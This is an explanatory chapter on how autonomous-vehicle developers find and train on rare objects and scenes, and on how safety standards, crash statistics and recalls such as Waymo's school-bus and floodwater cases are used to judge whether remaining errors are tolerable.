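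## Covering rare cases in training data

A recogniser trained on enough examples of deer would probably label a deer in the road correctly, so the car would not need a special rule for treating it as an unknown object. Developers therefore try to add rare cases to the training data before a car meets them. Ordinary driving supplies few examples, so they also search old recordings and generate artificial scenes.

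### Why more driving adds mostly more of the same

Object types follow a long-tailed distribution. A few, such as cars, pedestrians and signs, account for most of what a car passes, and a very large number of rare types make up the rest. Each rare type is unlikely to appear on a given drive, but a car will regularly encounter some rare type.

The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next object belongs to a type not yet seen:

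P(new type) ≈ N₁ / N,

where N is the number of objects recorded so far and N₁ is the number of types that occur exactly once among them. If a developer has recorded a million objects and 400 types occur once, the chance is 0.04%, or one new type per 2,500 objects. A car that passes 2,000 objects an hour, the invented figure used earlier, would meet a new type about every 75 minutes.

This works because an object picked at random from the million can stand in for the next one. Its type is missing from the other 999,999 only if it was the only example of that type, which is true of 400 of the million.

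More driving lowers the rate slowly. A type leaves N₁, the count of types seen only once, when a second example turns up, but newly discovered types take its place. If N₁ stayed at 400, the second million objects would add about 400 × ln 2, or 277, new types, and nearly all the other objects would be more cars, pedestrians and signs. Finding the next 277 types would take another two million objects, and the 277 after that another four million.

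One example of a type of object is rarely enough for training. If a type makes up one object in a million, collecting 5,000 examples, the number COCO's makers looked for, would mean recording about five billion objects. At 2,000 objects an hour, that would take 2.5 million hours of driving.

The estimate assumes that future driving resembles past driving, which does not hold in a new city. A count from Phoenix does not indicate how many unfamiliar types of object a car will encounter in London, where pillar boxes are common.

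The count of types seen once can also be wrong. If a fleet passes the same roadside sculpture every day and the software counts each sighting separately, the sculpture no longer counts as a type seen once, and the estimate is too low. Someone also has to sort the objects into types, because a recogniser with 80 labels cannot count types outside those labels.

### The curse of rarity

In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) use "curse of rarity" for the difficulty of learning from dangerous situations that are extremely rare and can vary in a huge number of ways, such as weather, road layout and other people's behaviour. They argue that the shape of the distribution is not the essential problem.

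A long tail consists of many rare types of object, which together make up a noticeable share of what the car encounters. The curse of rarity can arise with only one rare type. If deer were the only unusual objects on a road, there would be no long tail, but a network could still fail to learn to recognize them if they appeared in only one image per million.

Their mathematical argument concerns the small steps by which training adjusts a network's internal numbers. At each step, the software calculates the adjustment that each example calls for and takes the average. Let ρ be the share of examples that show the rare event. Liu and Feng assume that the adjustments from ordinary examples cancel out on average, so they add only noise to what the network learns about the rare event. They also assume that a single adjustment is about as large for an ordinary example as for a rare one. Then

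variance with all examples ≥ (1/ρ) × variance with the ordinary adjustments set to zero.

If ρ is one in a million, the ordinary examples make the variance at least a million times as large. The variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of examples, so the software would need at least a million times as many to reach the same precision.

Liu and Feng consider the second assumption most realistic at the start of training, when the network's weights are random. Later, the network labels most ordinary cars correctly with high confidence, so the cross-entropy loss produces only tiny adjustments from them. The millionfold figure therefore probably overstates the noise later in training. The network also learns about legs, wheels and shadows from ordinary images, which can help it recognise rare objects. The theorem helps explain why learning from rare events is slow, but it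 does not predict how much data a recogniser needs.

Safer cars make the problem worse, because they record fewer dangerous events to learn from. A wrong label in one frame may not matter, but a series of them can be dangerous, as in Tempe, and such a series is rarer than any single error. In an earlier version of their paper, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), Liu and Feng add that training needs recordings of crashes and also of near misses, which show how a car avoided a crash.

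### Searching fleet recordings

Developers with large fleets have already recorded many rare scenes but need a way to find them. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo searched 6,391,012 miles of recent recordings. Its software combined hand-written rules with a vision-language model and sorted scenes into categories such as construction, cyclists, special vehicles and foreign objects, including animals and furniture. The software selected 6,888 miles, or 0.1% of the total. Human reviewers then kept about 30% of that selection, roughly 2,000 miles, or 0.03% of the original distance.

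Waymo used this method to build a public collection of 4,021 driving segments, each 20 seconds long. About half are for training and the rest for validation and testing.

The 30% measures how much of the selection was worth keeping, not how many rare scenes the search missed. The rules rely on labels and tracks that Waymo's own software produced. If that software had confidently labelled a pillar box as a hydrant, a rule for finding strange objects would have missed the pillar box. People picked the scenes in one of Waymo's categories by hand, which can catch some of these errors.

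Developers can also look for cases where the software would have acted differently from a human driver. Liu and Feng mention that Tesla's "shadow mode" makes this comparison, though they found no published details. The comparison could expose the pillar box error if a driver parked in a space that the software would have rejected because it mistook the box for a hydrant. It would be less useful for objects that don't affect how people drive.

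### Choosing which images to label

Labelling takes time, so developers have to choose which images people look at. If a reviewer watched randomly chosen recordings, about 3 miles in 10,000 would show a rare scene, compared with about 3,000 in 10,000 after Waymo's search. The search therefore makes rare scenes roughly 930 times as common in the footage reviewed, or less than that if it missed many of them.

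Developers often pick images on which the recogniser's confidence is low or its top two labels have similar scores. This would select the flickering pillar box, but not the one labelled a hydrant with a score of 97.3%. To find confident errors, they can compare the outputs of two differently trained recognisers, or select objects whose features are far from the training examples.

Unfamiliarity scores may be more useful for finding rare cases to add to training data than for driving. In the earlier example, only 0.17% of flagged objects were really unknown, but that is still 17 times the rate in a random sample. False flags don't make a car brake at this stage, and if a person needs five seconds to dismiss each one, finding one unknown object among about 580 flagged objects takes about 50 minutes.

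### Giving rare types more weight

Developers can make better use of the rare examples they have by giving them more influence on training. One way is to multiply each example's cross-entropy loss by a weight for its type. If a dataset has 1,000 cars for every deer, a weight of 1,000 for deer and 1 for cars gives the two types equal influence. Showing the network each deer 1,000 times has much the same effect.

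According to Liu and Feng, rebalancing methods can usually handle imbalances of less than 1,000 to 1, but imbalances in safety-critical driving data often exceed a million to one. Giving a rare example more weight in training doesn't add information. If the data contain only one photograph of a deer and it is given a weight of a million, the network may just memorise that deer and the hedge behind it.

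Abrecht and colleagues point out that weights can also reflect the harm an error would do. A developer might give a pedestrian in the road more weight than one behind a fence, even if both are equally common in the data.

Weighting also distorts confidence scores. If the true probability of label i is pᵢ, training with weights leads the network towards

qᵢ = wᵢpᵢ / (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ).

Suppose an object has a 0.1% chance of being a hydrant and a 99.9% chance of being a mailbox, and training weights hydrants 100 times as heavily as mailboxes. The network should then output a hydrant probability of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.999), or 9.1%. A planner that skips a parking space when this probability exceeds 1% would skip this one, although the true probability is only 0.1%. Software can correct this by dividing each score by its class's weight and rescaling the results, as long as the developer remembers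 to include this step.

### Changing the background to find failures

Developers can use generated images to find where a recogniser fails. *Identifying Rare Failure Modes in Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems* (Zarei, Jutras and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Authentication that keeps a vehicle from a real photograph and replaces everything around it. An image generator turns random noise into a new background in small steps, following a text prompt such as "autumn scene with yellow foliage". At each step, the system alters the noise to increase the recogniser's error.

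The recogniser failed on 6.58% of the generated images by missing the vehicle, mislabelling it or reporting an object that wasn't there. Fog and rain tended to cause misses. When part of the road was visible behind a car's roof, the recogniser sometimes labelled the car a truck. Many failures persisted when the researchers changed the car's colour or the season, so these failures did not depend on one exact arrangement of pixels.

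The 6.58% comes from a deliberate search for failures, and some of the images had odd road markings or unnatural objects, so it is not an error rate for driving. The researchers started from only a few photographs of a white car, a truck and a drone. They did not retrain a recogniser on the resulting images, so the experiment measures how well the method finds failures but not whether training on those images would correct them.

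A language model then generated an explanation of each failure from a heat map of the image areas that most influenced the recogniser. It tended to report errors where there were none, and was right for only about 17% of the car images that had caused no failure. A developer who chose new training images based on these explanations would often correct the wrong thing.

### The truck hidden behind its trees

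*M4World* (2026) reports one of the largest gains from generated training data. M4World is a world model, a network that generates video of a street scene changing over time. Its developers wanted their recogniser to find trucks carrying large trees, whose branches hide almost the whole vehicle when seen from behind, but they had fewer than five clips of such trucks in hundreds of thousands of hours of driving.

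The researchers first trained the world model further on half tree-truck clips and half ordinary clips. They then had it generate 500 ten-second clips of these trucks in different scenes, and added the generated clips to 50,000 real ones to train the recogniser.

| Training data | Tree-hauling trucks found | Mean average precision on ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 real clips | 1.0% | 66.7 |
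| The same plus 500 generated clips | 69.7% | 66.8 |

The recogniser went from finding one of the 99 labelled examples to finding 69, with no loss on ordinary objects. However, such trucks are so rare in the recordings that the 99 examples probably come from only a few vehicles. The comparison also leaves out the simpler alternative of showing the recogniser the few real clips many times, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the variety of the generated scenes.

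Generated data often helps much less when real examples are plentiful. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* that earlier studies had trained recognisers on generated data first and real data afterwards, which doubled the amount of training. When they doubled the training on real data alone, a recogniser scored 38.4 out of 100 on nuScenes. Recognisers trained with data from four earlier generators had scored between 35.4 and 38.1 on the same object types.

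Zeng and colleagues developed their own method of inserting three-dimensional models of objects into real videos. Adding 420 altered samples to 28,130 real ones raised the score from 34.5 to 36.1 with standard training, but only from 38.4 to 38.7 with doubled training. Most of the object types in this test were common, so the result does not contradict the one for tree-hauling trucks, but it means studies of generated data need to keep the amount of training equal.

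*VERIA* (2026) focuses on rarer object types. Its method generates objects, checks that each has the right type and shape, and inserts matching camera images and lidar points into real scenes. This improved detection of rare types on nuScenes and a dataset from Lyft.

### Simulation built from dashcam video

Dashcams record far more places than developers' test fleets do, but usually with one forward-facing camera and no reliable measure of distance. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) turns dashcam videos of roadworks into simulated scenes. It matches each video with nearby Google Street View images, whose known positions are used to set the scene's scale. It then detects cones, barriers and vehicles, places them in three dimensions and adds a public map. This produced 4,244 scenes from 17 American cities.

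To check the scenes without labelling them by hand, the researchers replayed the original driver's path in a simulator and scored it out of 100. No driver in the videos had caused an accident, so a low score probably meant an error in the reconstruction or the map. Of the 4,244 scenes, 2,201 scored above 90.

The check may also remove some of the most useful scenes. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator penalises hard braking, and that it penalises crossing into an oncoming lane even when cones leave no other legal path.

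In the scenes that passed, planners that rely entirely on learning scored between 17.7 and 32.7. A planner based on hand-written rules scored 53.0, and one that combined learning with rules scored 57.5. Removing all other traffic changed most scores only slightly, so the layout of the roadworks was the main difficulty. Many planners followed the usual lanes when cones directed traffic elsewhere.

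The weakest learned planner's score rose as the researchers added new scenes from more cities to its training data, until it about matched the next-best learned planner, at 24.0. Ten cities were enough for most of the gain. Some of the gain may come from familiarity with the cities, because the test included scenes from all 17. Even with all the data, the planner scored less than half as high as the rule-based one.

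These tests cannot measure recognition. The simulator gives the planner the position and type of every object, so the planner never has to distinguish an orange cone from a child's orange jacket.

### Ordinary data and rare events

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLongTail*, also start from single-camera video, but generate the missing side and rear views. If the front camera recorded the rare object, that object is real and the generator fills in only the surroundings. They trained Alpamayo R1, a large pretrained driving model, on the results and tested it in a simulator on complex junctions, cyclists, uncommon vehicles and roadworks.

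The released model collided in 58.8% of the test scenes. After further training on 10,000 randomly chosen driving recordings, it collided in 11.1%. Versions whose training included rare events had no collisions, whether the side and rear views were real or generated, except for two that also used Waymo's rare scenes and collided in 5.6%.

The percentages are consistent with only 17 or 18 test scenes, which would make 11.1% two collisions and 5.6% one, so the difference between these versions could easily be chance. The drop from about ten collisions to two is harder to attribute to chance, and it came from ordinary recordings. For this model, a lack of rare examples did not cause most collisions in rare scenes.

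### What generated data can miss

A world model can produce a convincing street with the wrong object in it, such as a red American mailbox instead of the requested British pillar box. In a test of M4World, a vision-language model classified 90.6% of generated objects as the requested type, compared with 95.4% of objects in real videos. For written descriptions, the figures were 59.1% and 75.4%. The vision-language model evidently makes mistakes too, but if a generated object does not match its label, the recogniser trains on a wrong example.

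A generated object may look right but move wrongly. A generator trained on deer and dogs might show a kangaroo gliding with its feet near the ground instead of hopping, which would hide the problem Volvo found in Australia. Generated lidar data could also be too clean, showing a chain as a solid line of points when most real pulses would miss it.

Generated data also changes how often an object appears in training. The tree-hauling trucks appeared in about 1% of the clips used for training. If the original recordings lasted 200,000 hours and contained five ten-second clips of such trucks, the real rate was about one clip in 14 million. The recogniser could become too likely to classify overhanging branches as trucks, and its score on ordinary objects might not reveal this if the test images contained few such branches.

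The survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) warns that artefacts in generated data can harm a recogniser's calibration or bias a planner. It also notes that researchers have no standard way to measure how much of the long tail a dataset covers. Better performance on generated scenes may therefore not reduce the risk on real roads.

### Whether coverage is the remedy

The case for covering rare cases rests on three premises:

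1. Failures happen because the training data lack the necessary examples.
2. Developers can find those examples.
3. Adding them corrects the failure without causing new ones.

A lack of training examples explains the failures with the tree-hauling truck and the pillar box well, but it does not explain several of the failures on real roads. Uber's software would still have discarded the woman's earlier positions if it had been trained on more photographs of pedestrians, and training on more photographs of poles might not have corrected the damage score in Waymo's software.

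End-to-end systems replace such rules with learned behaviour, which examples could plausibly correct. In the roadworks tests, however, planners that learned their behaviour did much worse than the one with hand-written rules.

A large fleet can find the missing examples more easily. If 1,000 cars each pass 2,000 objects an hour, the fleet passes a one-in-a-million object about twice an hour. But someone has to notice it, and a confident wrong label gives little sign that the object is unusual. M4World generated examples of tree-hauling trucks, which its developers already knew were a problem. The Good–Turing estimate implies that some types remain unseen as long as new ones keep appearing just once in the data. An encounter with an unseen type is harmless if the car only misses a parking space, but it could be fatal if the object is in the road.

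The result for tree-hauling trucks is good evidence that new examples can correct a known failure without lowering the average score. New errors may still not show up in that average, because a recogniser could get worse on overturned trucks while its overall score for trucks barely changed. The further training that He and colleagues used to reduce false detections slightly lowered accuracy on known objects. A correction may also fail to carry over to other cases, as Alcorn and colleagues found when they added difficult poses to the training data.

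If a developer made 1,000 such corrections and 2% of them each caused a new error, there would be 20 new errors, some perhaps as rare as the original ones. Rerunning old test scenes after every update can reveal when a corrected failure returns, but it won't reveal errors in kinds of scenes nobody has collected.

Large pretrained models might make it unnecessary to collect every rare case. Liu and Feng point out that people typically learn to drive in under 100 hours, without seeing most of the hazards they will later handle. They suggest that models with broad knowledge of language and images could generalise similarly, though such models can also invent things that aren't there. On LostAndFound, open-vocabulary recognisers with well-chosen prompts found far more objects than a conventional one, which supports Liu and Feng's suggestion.

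With only its pretraining, Alpamayo R1 collided in more than half of the rare scenes until it received further training. A newer version, Alpamayo 1.5, did no better as released, colliding in 61.1%. Broadly trained models still seem to need new examples, but fewer of them. M4World learned to generate tree-hauling trucks from fewer than five clips, and open-vocabulary recognisers found far more Chinese street fixtures after fine-tuning on local examples. A pretrained recogniser might therefore need only a modest set of British photographs to identify pillar boxes reliably.

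Liu and Feng also recommend reducing the number of dangerous situations a car gets into, for example through defensive driving rules or roadside sensors. A roadside camera could detect a deer behind a hedge before the car's own sensors could. However, they caution that the added delay and complexity of such systems can make decisions worse in an emergency.

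## Judging whether the remaining errors are tolerable

No training set covers every rare case, so a developer has to decide whether the remaining errors are rare or mild enough for the car to drive without a supervisor. Engineering standards describe how to justify that decision. Crash records later provide evidence of whether it was right, as do recalls issued after someone finds an error the developer missed.

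### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though nothing in the car is broken. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a dead sensor. A recogniser that labels a pillar box as a hydrant is working as built, so the error falls under ISO 21448. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether the car behaves hazardously in them.

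| | Car behaves safely | Car behaves hazardously |
|---|---|---|
| Known to the developer | Driving past a pillar box that it mistakes for a hydrant | A person crossing outside a crosswalk, for Uber after the Tempe crash and before it changed the software |
| Unknown to the developer | Driving past a roadside sculpture that nobody has tested | A wooden pole with no kerb around it, until a Waymo car hit one |

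Engineers can reproduce a known hazardous scenario, change the software or stop the car from operating in those conditions, and test again. They can't write a test for a scenario nobody has thought of, so ISO 21448 calls for developers to search for unknown hazardous scenarios by analysing what could confuse each sensor, varying conditions in simulation and driving long distances on ordinary roads. Developers also have to argue that the risk from any scenarios they didn't find is low enough, and to keep watching for new ones after release.

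The standard doesn't set a limit for tolerable risk, so developers choose an acceptance criterion, such as causing no more injuries per mile than human drivers do. They then derive a validation target from it, such as a number of test miles without hazardous behaviour.

The Good–Turing estimate gives a rough rate at which further driving will reveal kinds of hazardous scenario that testing has not yet found. Suppose a test fleet drives 10 million miles and finds four kinds exactly once each. A new kind should then appear about every 2.5 million miles, or nearly every week for a fleet that covers two million miles a week. The estimate does not measure how severe the next one will be.

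### Training data, surprises and the law

ISO/PAS 8800, a specification from December 2024, applies similar thinking to neural networks. It treats the data as a component with its own requirements. Developers have to work out what the data must contain for the car to be safe, check it for gaps and wrong labels, keep the test data independent of the training data, and revise both after release. For a car entering Britain, one requirement might be a minimum number of labelled pillar boxes, including some at night and in rain. This process should catch objects that somebody thought to require, which is most of its value, but it will miss objects that nobody thought of.

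UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, goes further on unforeseen cases. It requires a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the car is acceptably safe in its operational design domain, and an independent assessor to check it. It sets no pass mark for recognition and no minimum mileage, but developers must state the assumptions behind the argument and measure in service whether they hold. If a safety case assumed that the software hits only one roadside pole in a million, a second scraped pole in the same month would count against the whole case, even if the damage was trivial.

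Following these three documents is voluntary. The European Union has had a binding rule since 2022, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, under which a manufacturer must demonstrate before approval that a fully automated vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The regulation gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, which at an average of 30 mph would be one death per 300 million miles. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, without giving a figure. The United States has no such federal approval step. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA acts when it finds a defect.

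### The rule of three

A validation target in miles needs some statistics behind it. Let λ be the true rate of deaths per mile. If deaths occur independently and the rate stays constant, the probability of none in n miles is

P(no deaths) = e^(−λn).

If λ is the death rate per mile, the probability of driving n miles without a death falls to 5% when λn = −ln 0.05, or about 3. So after n miles without a death, we can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

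NHTSA's estimates put the US rate at about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024 and about 1.1 in 2025. To show that a car does no worse than the 2025 figure, a fleet would need

n = 3 / 0.000000011 ≈ 273 million miles

without a death. Meeting the European indication at 30 mph would take about 900 million.

Even a fleet much safer than the average human driver could fail this test. A fleet as safe as the average human driver would have only a 5% chance of driving 273 million miles without a death. The chance would be 22% for a fleet twice as safe and 74% for one ten times as safe.

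Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, which is close to the target. But the rule of three doesn't apply, because the record contains a death. In January 2025, a speeding car ran into a row of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another vehicle. The Waymo's recogniser wasn't to blame, but the national rate includes deaths in which one of the drivers was blameless, so a fair comparison has to include them for Waymo too. With one death, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and the distance needed rises to about 431 million miles. With two deaths, it becomes 6.3, and the distance rises to about 573 million miles.

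The national rate is also only a rough benchmark for a taxi in a city, since it covers rural roads and motorways.

### Why a software update resets part of the count

The formula assumes a constant rate, but every software update can change it. For example, Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars began driving past stopped school buses only with the software release of 20 August 2025. Its cars had driven more than 100 million miles by then, but those miles could not have revealed an error that the new release introduced.

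Waymo released corrected software on 5 November, 11 weeks later. NHTSA estimated at the time that the cars covered about two million miles a week, so the faulty version drove at most about 22 million miles. Even with no deaths over that distance, the upper bound on the death rate would be 13.6 per 100 million miles, about 12 times the national figure. A developer that updates its software every few months never collects enough miles on any one version to show that its death rate is as low as the national figure.

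Discarding the older miles would be too strict, because most of the software carries over from one version to the next. A rough compromise is to count each old mile as a fraction w of a new one. With 250 million old miles and 22 million new ones, all without a death, the upper bound is 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles if w is 1, 2.0 if w is a half and 6.4 if w is a tenth. Nobody has a good way to measure w. Rerunning recorded scenes on the new version supports a higher value, but Waymo presumably did that in August 2025 as well.

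### Fifty million miles in four cities

Crashes are far more common than deaths, so a fleet's crash rate becomes measurable much sooner. The most careful independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint submitted to a journal, compares Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same urban areas from 2021 to 2024. It excludes interstates and freeways, where driverless Waymo cars did not yet operate.

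Finding comparable crashes was the hard part. NHTSA required companies to report even slight contact, while human drivers in the US fail to report more than half of their crashes to the police. The researchers merged duplicate reports from all companies into 977 incidents and excluded those that were not crashes, happened off public roads or occurred during manual driving. They then read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted "maybe" as yes, which biases the comparison against Waymo. Of these crashes, 64 involved a driverless Waymo car.

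| Urban area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Overall, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than the human rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. The Austin figure is based on two crashes, too few to tell us much. Weighting the human rates by where Waymo drove gives a human rate of 3.84 crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate was still 67% lower than that, so the mix of cities doesn't explain the result.

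Other differences are harder to remove. The human figures cover whole urban areas, so the San Francisco benchmark includes Oakland, where Waymo did not drive. They also cover every vehicle type and hour of the day. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human ones, which suggests that its cars spent more of their time on slow streets. Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent for Waymo, but about half of its cars that crashed were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. These differences could account for part of the gap, but probably not all of it, especially as studies with other methods have found similar reductions.

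The result is much weaker for the kinds of crash that a recognition error would most obviously cause. The rate ratio below is Waymo's rate divided by the human rate, so 1 means no difference.

| Crash involved | Waymo crashes | Rate ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| A cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |
| A fixed object | 1 | 0.15 | 0.02 to 1.09 |

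All three intervals include 1. The data fit a large improvement, but they also fit none.

There were no deaths in Waymo's 50 million miles, but this is weak evidence that its fleet is safer than human drivers. Human drivers in the comparison were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. A fleet with the same rate would average 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles, and would have none about one time in three.

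The comparison mostly leaves out low-speed errors around parking. The researchers excluded incidents in garages and driveways because police reports usually omit them, and they did not count being struck by a parking gate arm as a crash.

### Whether a better average is enough

The case for relying on the average is that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. At the human rate, 50 million miles would have produced about 203 crashes, and Waymo had 64. The people who would have been in the other 139 crashes are better off, whatever strange mistakes the software makes elsewhere. Jonathan Adkins, head of the association of US state highway safety offices, argued in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive that people should judge the technology by data over millions of miles, not by "a single viral video". On this view, delay adds crashes because human drivers cover miles that safer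 cars could have covered, although nobody attributes those crashes to caution.

In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" and said that current data collection could not track a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues add that a lower crash rate than humans have doesn't by itself make a service "safe", because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. A car could beat that average and still fall short of the British Act's standard of a careful and competent driver.

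A deeper objection is that the cars in a fleet share their faults, as the two Waymo cars that hit the same towed pickup did. Suppose one fleet causes about 10 deaths a year through unrelated errors. Another has a 1% chance each year of a shared fault that kills 1,000 people, and otherwise causes no deaths. Both average 10 deaths a year. Over any five years, though, the second fleet has a 95% chance of causing no deaths, and it would then look safer to anyone comparing past averages. These are invented extremes, and a developer would probably notice a shared fault long before it killed 1,000 people, but an average over past miles still leaves out faults that haven't yet caused crashes.

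An average also may not show who bears the risk. If software halved crashes overall but became more dangerous for children boarding school buses, the additional crashes would barely affect the total, because such crashes are rare.

The average is good evidence about safety on ordinary streets in these four cities up to 2024, and driverless taxis appear not to have made those streets more dangerous. That supports letting a service run, but it doesn't justify leaving a known hazardous scenario uncorrected. ISO 21448 doesn't allow developers to offset such a scenario against a good average without examining the scenario itself, so much depends on whether corrections work.

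### School buses in Austin and Atlanta

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for one, then drove around its front, close to children who were getting off, and continued along its other side. NHTSA opened an investigation based on a single media report of the incident. The agency reasoned in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that similar incidents had likely happened before, because Waymo's cars were driving two million miles a week.

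More incidents turned up, and by late November the Austin school district had documented 19. In an email to Waymo, NHTSA asked whether the company would stop driving, as the district wanted, while children were travelling to and from school (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

According to Waymo's recall report, the software had a rule against obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. The August release changed how it predicted what other road users intended to do, and it began to classify cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus as blocking that bus, or another priority vehicle, and needing to move on. Since the cars were already responding to the bus, they had evidently detected it, and Waymo does not attribute the fault to recognition. The fault therefore lay between motion prediction and planning, and more labelled photographs of school buses would not have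 helped.

Waymo updated all its cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a safety recall for 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 citations linked to illegally passing school buses and no collisions. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, but the school district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software.

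In a later incident, a person made the recognition error. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up children and sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the question as "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. These findings are preliminary, but they suggest that the software detected its own uncertainty and requested help, as an engineer would want, and that the wrong answer then led the stopped car to pass the bus.

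The same incident gives some support to Waymo's comparison with human drivers. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were not Waymo's, and four of the six passed before the Waymo car started moving again.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a safety recall has worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the agency did so because most of the incidents had occurred after the date of the remedy. Among other things, the agency wants to find out what caused the later incidents, so it has not yet blamed either recognition or planning for them.

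Most of the incidents could have come after the remedy even if it worked, because the faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks, while the corrected software had been on the road for about fifty by the time of the query. Suppose 40 incidents happened before the remedy and 60 after (invented figures). The rate would have fallen from 4.4 a week to 1.2, a drop of almost three quarters, while the fleet was growing. However, The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that Waymo told Reuters it had received no citations since March 2026. If the incidents stopped then too, all 60 happened within about 15 weeks of the remedy, at 4 a week. In that case the November update barely helped, and something Waymo did later solved the problem. But incidents may have continued without citations, because somebody has to see the car and report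 it.

The rule of three also applies to corrections, with encounters in place of miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car illegally passes fewer than one in 1,000 stopped school buses, Waymo would need about 3,000 consecutive encounters without a violation. School buses are one of the easier cases because a large fleet could collect that many encounters within a school year, while collecting as many with overturned trucks might take decades.

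### Floodwater

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed, and drove into it. Waymo filed a safety recall in May for up to 3,791 vehicles and afterwards paused service in several cities.

The report's section on the cause is blank. It says the car may slow but not stop "in response to detecting" a flooded lane, which suggests a fault in the planner rather than in recognition. This isn't certain, because the software also has to estimate the water's depth, which is hard to judge from the surface, even for people. An error in that estimate would be closer to a recognition failure.

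The safety recall covers software going back to March 2022, so a fault can evidently remain in a fleet for four years and more than 200 million miles before the weather, road and speed that trigger it coincide.

On the day of the incident, Waymo introduced an interim remedy that used weather information and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. In ISO 21448 terms, this removed a known hazardous scenario by shrinking the operational design domain. It did not improve the cars' own handling of floods. Such a restriction works at once and needs no training data, but it fails if a storm arrives without warning, and passengers lose service in bad weather. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report.

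A month later the company followed the same sequence for closed construction zones on freeways, which its cars could enter and drive through at speed. It stopped freeway driving, began updating the software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June. This remedy does involve recognition, at least in part, since NHTSA describes it as software that detects when the car is in a construction zone and avoids entering one.

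### Avride's 16 crashes

Avride, a smaller developer that works with Uber, tests automated cars in Texas with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2026 after identifying 16 crashes, most of them apparently in Dallas and some in Austin, one with a minor injury. According to The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents, the agency found that Avride's cars had changed lanes into other vehicles or into their path, failed to slow down for slow or stopped vehicles, and hit stationary objects that stuck out into the lane. NHTSA said this might indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence".

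In August Avride filed a safety recall for 223 vehicles. The register describes the defect as software that may change lanes, merge or veer without yielding or keeping a safe distance, and gives no underlying cause. "Assertiveness" suggests a planning fault, but a car can also cut in on a vehicle it has missed or whose speed it has misjudged, so the description fits a recognition fault too. It fits the collisions with stationary objects less well. An object partly in the lane is a well-known problem for both recognition and planning, and the recall summary does not clearly cover it.

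Avride was due to update every car by 31 August, and it says its incidents have become steadily less frequent relative to its mileage. That may be true, but Waymo is the only company running such cars that publishes enough mileage for Teoh and colleagues to calculate a rate. Without knowing how many miles Avride's cars drove before and after August, outsiders cannot tell whether sixteen crashes is many or few, or whether the update made a difference.
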